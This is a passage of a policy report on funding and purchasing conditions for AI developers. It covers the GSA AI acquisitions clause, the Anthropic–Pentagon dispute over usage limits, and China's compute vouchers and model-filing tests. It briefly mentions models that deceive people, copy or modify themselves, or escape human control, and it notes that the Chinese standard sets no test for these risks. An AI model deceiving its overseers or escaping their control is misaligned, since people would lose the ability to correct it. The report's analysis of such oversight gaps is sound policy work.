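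The General Services Administration (GSA) clause on AI acquisitions still contains vague terms. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" and called the original requirement unworkable. Safety clauses risk the same problem, because a supplier cannot plan for a test if nobody can define what it measures.

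### How the clause treats open models

The final clause distinguishes three kinds of openness. A fully open model is one whose design, weights, code and training data are all public. An open-weight model is one whose weights are public but whose training code and data are not. An open component is freely licensed software used in a system. Contractors do not have to apply the foreign-control rules to fully open models or open components, but open-weight models are not exempt.

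The distinction makes some sense for detecting foreign interference. An outside expert can search public training data for signs that somebody planted a hidden flaw, but can learn much less from the weights alone. However, the developers of most of the strongest downloadable models publish only the weights, so few of these models would qualify.

Openness is a poor measure of a model's danger. A fully open model that can help design a weapon is at least as easy to misuse as an open-weight model with the same abilities, because anyone can download either. The exemption concerns who controls a model, so an exempt model should still be tested for dangerous abilities before it is published.

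### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious conflict over purchasing terms was between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. When Anthropic refused, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology.

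The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March 2026. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation, and that the government also removed it from GSA's main contract catalogue. GSA published its first draft clause the same week. Baker Botts argues that the draft would have made the Pentagon's demand a standard term for every AI supplier.

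Each side had a reasonable concern. The Pentagon can argue that laws and elected officials should decide how the military operates, and that it cannot rely on a supplier that might restrict a system during an operation. Anthropic can argue that a company should be free to decline work it considers dangerous, and that the government could have bought from another supplier. A supply-chain designation goes further than ending a contract because it can discourage defence contractors from using the company's products in their own government work.

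The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

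Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. As reported, neither decides whether the government may ask every supplier, as an ordinary contract term, to give up its usage limits.

### When a customer overrides a supplier's safeguards

The three main ways a developer can limit a model are to train it to refuse some requests, add filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and forbid certain uses in its terms of service. GSA's March draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, but it provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Read literally, this would have applied to both a filter against questions about biological weapons and a ban on military uses.

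The draft also contradicted itself. Baker Botts notes that developers make models refuse some questions because the answers would be unreliable. A supplier that removed these refusals to comply with one paragraph of the draft might have broken another, which required truthful answers.

Such a rule would have affected which companies won federal work. If cautious developers had left the federal market, agencies would have bought from those with fewer limits or less ability to refuse the government's terms. An entrant that earns 60% of its revenue from the government could hardly refuse, whatever its safety policy. One government office might then have made the company add safeguards while another required it to switch them off.

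A funding programme should therefore distinguish limits that reflect a company's own view of acceptable uses from safeguards that an independent tester has found necessary, such as a filter that stops a model from explaining how to spread a pathogen. A government may reasonably want the law to decide the company's limits. But the terms of the award should prevent agencies from using a purchasing contract to remove the necessary safeguards without the tester's agreement. If biodefence researchers need an unfiltered version, the developer could supply it to named users in a secure facility.

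GSA dropped the ban on refusals in June, but the final clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service. The clause's effect on safeguards will therefore depend on what each contract requires.

### How much leverage purchasing gives

For the largest developers, federal contracts are small compared with private sales. In July 2025, Anthropic announced a two-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, or $25 million a quarter if the Pentagon spent it all evenly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The contract would have been about 1.8% of revenue in the 2025 quarter and 0.15% in the 2026 quarter. A company in that position can refuse terms it dislikes without losing much revenue.

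Prices have sometimes been so low that withholding payment would not penalize the supplier. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 through OneGov deals, which GSA negotiates directly with suppliers for the whole government. The companies presumably wanted agencies to adopt their products and pay more later, so the government's leverage was access to that future business.

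Exclusion can also cost a company far more than the contract. A bank or defence contractor may avoid a supplier that the Pentagon has called a risk, even if no rule requires it to. But officials would be reluctant to impose such a large penalty for a missed security update. GSA's clause provides a smaller one. If a supplier loses its contract for breach, the government can charge it up to 25% of the order's value towards the cost of taking the system out of service.

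Large suppliers can also threaten to leave. Some warned in August that they might sell to agencies through channels outside GSA, according to Will. This may help explain why GSA retreated twice in seven months.

Small suppliers have less choice. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and relies on a larger developer's model. Under the March draft, the company would have had to vouch for that developer's compliance, even though it used the model under a standard online agreement that it had no power to negotiate. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) objected to the June draft on behalf of small technology companies. The final clause's best-efforts duty is more realistic, but small firms must still keep records, collect attestations and arrange access for government testers.

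Few small companies have dealt with GSA on the same terms as the leading developers. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reports that GSA signed that contract with a Maryland firm in October 2026. An entrant usually sells to agencies through a larger contractor, so it takes on the duties the contractor passes down and has little say over the price.

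Purchasing conditions therefore have the most influence on companies that need federal customers, and many new developers may be among them. For a developer seeking its first large contract, a $25 million order could be worth more than all its private sales. The government could ask that company to protect its model weights well and submit to independent testing, provided the contract price covered the cost of both.

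### Weight security and catastrophic risks

None of these purchasing rules appears to require sellers to meet a stated level of security for model weights. FedRAMP and GSA's clause protect agencies' systems and data, but not the copies of the weights that a developer keeps elsewhere.

The rules do not appear to require suppliers to test for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control. M-24-10 came close by encouraging agencies to ask for red-team results, but agencies could ignore this. The federal scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. The gap exists partly because purchasing offices check whether a product will work and keep the agency's information safe, while a stolen copy of the model mostly harms people outside the agency.

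Congress has gone further on security. According to Baker Botts, section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 is the basis for requirements covering source code, model weights and training methods, though these had not been issued by March 2026. They would be the nearest American equivalent to the authorisation scheme that Mitch and colleagues proposed. But the Pentagon would have to write and enforce them, and they would apply only to companies that want its contracts.

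### How long the conditions lasted

| Condition | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | The next president revoked it after less than 15 months |
| M-24-10's rules on using AI | March 2024 to April 2025 | OMB replaced the memo after about a year |
| M-24-18's terms for ordinary AI contracts | Applied from 23 March 2025 | OMB issued a replacement 11 days later |
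| GSA's ban on refusals | Proposed in March 2026 | GSA dropped it after 103 days, before it took effect |
| Executive Order 14319 | Since July 2025 | Still in force, but GSA removed most of its wording from the final clause |

These periods are short compared with the time it takes to build strong security. If moving from SL3 to SL4 takes 18 months, as in the earlier example, a developer that started when Biden signed his order would not have finished when Trump revoked it. A company that expects a rule to disappear has good reason to delay the expensive parts of complying.

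The change of president explains most of the early reversals, but the GSA clause changed twice within one administration. The final version could change again, because GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a temporary departure from its normal regulations. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

Putting a rule in statute gives it some protection from a change of president. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required OMB to make sure that AI contracts followed its guidance, and the Biden and Trump administrations both issued purchasing memos under that law. The duty to have rules survived, but each president decided much of what the rules required. A law that required only "appropriate" security for model weights would leave presidents the same freedom.

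The record also suggests that conditions last longer when they serve the government as a customer. Requirements to protect agencies' data and give notice of weaker safeguards stayed in every version of the GSA clause. Rules about the wider effects of AI changed more with politics, although the right to appeal against high-impact decisions is an important exception. Requirements to secure model weights might be easier to defend as protection for a model the government depends on than as protection for the public, even if the public has more to lose.

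Executive action is faster, however. GSA took about seven months to turn its first draft into a binding clause, whereas two years passed between the CHIPS Act and its first final award. A programme could combine legislation with executive action. Congress would require developers to secure their model weights and undergo independent testing, and each award would fix the level of security for its full term. Officials would update the lists of tests and controls as the technology changed.

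## China's compute vouchers and model filing

Chinese cities use compute vouchers to pay part of AI developers' bills for rented computing power. National rules require AI services that are open to the public and could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Some local governments ask for proof of filing before they pay, or pay more to companies that have it. Funders elsewhere could also make computing support depend on a regulator's test, but the Chinese test mostly concerns content and training data.

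### How a compute voucher works

With a compute voucher, the government pays part of the cost of a developer's contract with a data centre. The stated aim of the Jiangxi provincial government's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* is to make computing cheaper and encourage more organisations to use it. Applicants must be companies, universities or research institutes registered in the province, with no ties to the company that rents them the chips. Most cities have a similar ban on ties, which stops a firm from renting chips to itself to collect the subsidy.

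In July 2025, Shanghai announced RMB 600 million (about $83 million) of compute vouchers. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), the city pays up to 30% of a company's cost of renting compute. District governments can help raise this to as much as 100% for one year, under a principle of supporting firms while they are young and small.

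Shenzhen pays up to 50% of a company's compute contract, or up to 60% if the company is less than a year old. An applicant must spend at least RMB 500,000 a year and can receive up to RMB 10 million (Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau, *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南*, 2025). In 2024, the limit was RMB 3 million for small firms and RMB 2 million for larger ones (the bureau's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南*).

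Beijing's terms for 2026, in the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明*, depend on the type of project.

| Project | Share of the bill | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Work by approved research institutions on subjects such as robotics and AI for science | 50% | RMB 30 million |
| Projects on a national list or in line with the city's AI plans, with contracts of at least RMB 20 million | 20% | RMB 5 million |
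| Open-source projects | 20% | RMB 1 million |
| Models filed or registered since 1 January 2026 | 10% | RMB 300,000 |

Even the largest of these awards, about $4.1 million, would buy only about 2 million GPU-hours at $2 each. The award is also far less than the $18 million the hypothetical entrant would spend on security and testing.

Beijing repays the developer after it has used the computing power. In Shenzhen, the developer deducts the voucher from its bill, and the data centre claims the money from the city once the work is done. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) requires the data centre to submit invoices, records of the work and interim training results. Shenzhen's arrangement suits a startup with little cash, because the data centre waits for the city's payment instead.

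Shanghai asks for the most detailed evidence. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) requires applicants to list every training task with its chip type, model size, amount of data, and start and end times to the second. Reviewers can ask to see the original log for any entry. Applicants must also submit an auditor's report and promise to repay the subsidy if officials find a breach.

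Officials could use the same records, which they already collect, to enforce safety conditions by identifying recipients that need closer attention. The worked example in Shanghai's form shows 128 Nvidia A800 chips rented for 90 days, with 10,190 chip-days of actual use. If each chip does 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the total is about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, just above the level at which Mitch and colleagues would require yearly security audits.

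### How model filing works

China's filing rules began with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and extended to synthetic media in January 2023, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed in August 2023. A developer goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the rules apply. They cover services for the public in mainland China that could shape opinion or mobilise people, but not models that a company only develops or uses internally.
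2. It assesses its training data and the model's answers against a technical standard.
3. It applies to the internet regulator in its province.
4. The provincial office reviews the application, and the CAC completes the filing and publishes the service's name.
5. The developer displays the model's name and filing number in its product.

Many services must also file their algorithms directly with the CAC. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement. A company that builds an application on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local regulator.

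The number of filed services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered applications. The regulator added 133 services in September and October, so the system can handle many filings.

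### What the assessment tests

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the main tests in February 2024, in the technical document TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and kept the same general approach. The 2024 document requires the following samples.

| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
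| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test is a useful idea for any funder, because it stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

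The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial rules, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

Sampling detects common faults well. If 8% of a model's answers are unacceptable, the model has about a 99% chance of passing the 1,000-question test. If 12% are unacceptable, the chance falls to about 3%. But a model that gave usable instructions for a weapon once in every 1,000 answers would almost certainly pass, and so would one that answered 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. To catch such dangers, testers need to look for the worst answer a determined user can get.

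TC260-003 tells developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and for misuse in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control at greater length, but it is voluntary guidance.

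The standard has little on protecting model weights. It calls for developers to keep their training systems separate from the systems that serve users, which makes some thefts harder, but it does not require anyone to test the defenses by trying to steal the weights. Companies do not have to file models they have not offered to the public, even though an unreleased model may be the most valuable to a thief.

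Later rules have mostly kept the same focus on content and users. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated material, in force since September 2025, and rules for AI services with human-like personalities, in force since July 2026.

### How closely the money depends on filing

Beijing has the most explicit requirement for developers. Its document list for the 2026 compute vouchers requires companies seeking computing power to provide "proof of model filing or registration". Read literally, this applies to every applicant, but the eligibility conditions mention filing only for newly filed models, which can receive at most RMB 300,000. A research institute working on robots, for example, may have no public service to file, so officials may not ask it for proof.

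The requirement has become stricter. In 2024, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券补贴政策申报说明* listed five conditions for a compute voucher, and none concerned filing. The bureau's 2025 rules, *算力券补贴申报说明*, required a launch approval number, but only from companies offering general-purpose AI agents, whose agents also needed more than 50,000 daily users.

Zhuhai, a smaller city in Guangdong province, proposed a higher subsidy rate for companies that had filed. Its municipal government's *珠海市推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施（征求意见稿）* (2025), a draft for public comment, offered to pay up to 50% of a company's computing bill, or up to 60% if the company had filed an algorithm for synthetic media or a generative AI service. At either rate, a company could receive no more than RMB 10 million a year, which limits the value of the higher rate.

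| Annual computing bill | Subsidy without filing | Subsidy with filing | Reward for filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB 2 million | RMB 1 million | RMB 1.2 million | RMB 0.2 million |
| RMB 10 million | RMB 5 million | RMB 6 million | RMB 1 million |
| RMB 16.7 million | RMB 8.3 million | RMB 10 million | RMB 1.7 million |
| RMB 20 million or more | RMB 10 million | RMB 10 million | Nothing |

The largest developers would have had no reason to file for the bonus, although they are the most likely to build a dangerous model. A funder that wants to influence them should raise both the cap and the rate for compliant companies. It is unclear whether Zhuhai adopted the bonus. Macau Daily Times' *Zhuhai launches $68.9M in vouchers for AI, robotics* describes the launched programme as covering up to 50% and does not mention a higher rate.

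Other governments pay cash for a completed filing. Rules from the Haizhu district of Guangzhou, reproduced by the trade site Laoyaoba, offer up to RMB 1 million to a company that files its first generative AI model. The Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区工业和信息化产业发展专项资金关于支持人工智能高质量发展若干措施*, apparently a draft from 2024, would pay RMB 2 million for each of the first ten high-performing industry models to pass filing. These payments reward companies for obeying a law that already applies to services offered to the public, but they may still speed up compliance and they help small companies pay the fixed cost of an assessment.

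Model filing is most consistently required for model vouchers, which subsidise companies that buy AI services. Under the Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *深圳市工业和信息化局打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程* (2026), a buyer can get back up to 30% of its spending, normally up to RMB 1 million, but only if the supplier or a related company has filed the model with the CAC. In 2024, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *模型券奖励政策申报说明* also required buyers to use filed models.

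The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area added the same condition more recently. An earlier version of its voucher terms, *人工智能“模型券”专项奖励（标杆型示范应用场景方向）办事指南*, did not mention filing. The newer terms, *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026), require filing and provide for paying up to 50% of the cost.

Subsidising buyers can put considerable pressure on developers to file their models. Suppose a Shenzhen company is choosing between two equally good models that each cost RMB 2 million a year, and only one has been filed. The voucher reduces the buyer's cost for the filed model to RMB 1.4 million, so the other developer would have to cut its price by 30% to compete. The pressure continues after training ends, when a developer has already received all its compute vouchers. A Western funder could similarly subsidise customers that buy from developers with certified security.

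Several large compute schemes have no filing condition. Shanghai's measures and its 2026 application notice do not mention one, and neither does *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's seven-point checklist for compute vouchers. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026) offers up to RMB 20 million, with conditions about the applicant's record, the chips and the dates of use. The documents do not explain why they omit a filing condition, but one likely reason is that a developer cannot file a model it has not yet trained.

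Some of these schemes have other safety conditions. In Shenzhen, applicants whose projects raise ethical or safety issues, including in biology and medicine, must follow national rules and supply any approvals those rules require. Beijing does not pay for computing equipment that national authorities have declared unsafe. Shanghai makes buyers of models and training data promise not to endanger national security or public safety, but its application pack contains no such pledge for compute vouchers.

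Chinese cities have been more willing to use subsidy rates to favour domestic technology. The Wenzhou municipal government's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025) generally subsidises computing services that use Chinese technology at up to 30%, and others at up to 10%. This 20-percentage-point gap is twice the bonus Zhuhai proposed for filing.

### Evidence on results

MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in China in six months. Shanghai has attracted more than 600 one-person AI companies with vouchers and other help, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai accelerates the development of the OPC enterprise cluster* (2026). But neither figure measures how many of these companies would have started without public support, and a one-person company is very unlikely to train a frontier model.

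Filing has evidently not stopped large numbers of companies from launching services, and local governments compete over it. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), the Beijing municipal government celebrates more than 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total at the time. This competition can help developers, because cities want them to get through the process. In Zhuhai, a district centre with more than 70 companies offers startups offices, data and help with compliance, according to China Services Info's *Zhuhai's Xiangzhou district home to two new AI firms* (2025). Competition could also make local reviewers less strict, though the CAC's final say reduces that risk.

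Vouchers may slow small companies down in other ways. In 2025, model developers needed at least RMB 80 million in computing costs to qualify for Beijing's compute vouchers, so a startup with RMB 5 million in costs got nothing. The 2026 terms admit small companies but pay them little. A company also has to pass the filing in time. Beijing's 2026 vouchers cover computing used between September 2025 and March 2026, so a developer that trained during those months but was still waiting for its filing number could miss the subsidy.

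Shenzhen has made its model vouchers easier to get by cutting the minimum spending from RMB 1 million to RMB 500,000 in 2026 and removing an expert review. Officials can still take 90 working days to approve a claim, not counting any audit or site visit, and the buyer must pay the full bill in the meantime.

The vouchers also help to fill data centres. The government of Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, describes its subsidy as a way to "absorb" computing resources (*渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）*, 2025). CAICT, a state research institute, names poor matching of supply and demand as a growing constraint on the industry (*智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）*, 2026). Shanghai has about 8% of China's AI computing capacity, and Qiao and Huang report broad agreement there that growth through capital and scale alone is reaching its limit (*上海智算产业向高质量要生产力*, 2026).

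These accounts do not give the share of chips that are idle. But a government with empty data centres has a reason to attract customers and will be reluctant to turn them away over poor security. The UK can be stricter because its startups ask for more computing time than is available.

The cities' rules forbid the kinds of cheating officials expect: deals between related companies, claims for the same costs under two programmes, and applications written by paid agents. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau's *深圳市科技创新局2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025) admits only licensed data centres that can log how much computing each customer uses. Shenzhen recovers improperly obtained model-voucher money in full with interest, while Beijing gives companies that break their commitments six months to repay. The rules include no data on how often companies have cheated or repaid, so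 it is unclear from them whether these threats work better than the American clawbacks.

### Which parts could work elsewhere

The CAC says that filing promotes both innovation and the orderly use of AI. Officials who run the model vouchers in Shenzhen and Beijing can also check a model's filing number against a public list instead of judging the model themselves. Few grants offices in other countries employ AI experts, but they could check a certificate in the same way.

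Foreign critics object that the filing system enforces political censorship. CAISI, the US testing centre, has evaluated Chinese models for censorship as well as ability. The filing standard supports the criticism, since the first group of risks it lists is content that violates "core socialist values". The filing assessment also covers privacy and discrimination, so it is not only a political test. But once public money depends on a single certificate, whoever writes the test can add political requirements to it. The US neutrality rules for federal AI purchases carry a similar risk. A funder can reduce this risk by fixing the certificate's purpose in law.

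One approval can also cover many products. The 955 registered applications all rely on models that have already been through the national process, so their developers don't have to repeat it. But if the national test misses a flaw in a popular model, every application built on that model may have the same flaw.

Updates are another weak point. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing details of only one service, although more than 1,100 had completed filing by the end of August. Developers may have reported other updates that did not alter the published details, but a customer cannot tell from the filing number which version of a model the assessors tested.

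A funder that copies the Chinese arrangement needs to add the missing tests. It could require separate certificates covering dangerous abilities, safeguards and weight security. A developer can get the security certificate before it receives any computing time, but it can get the other two only once there is a model to test, so the funder should hold back part of the voucher until then.
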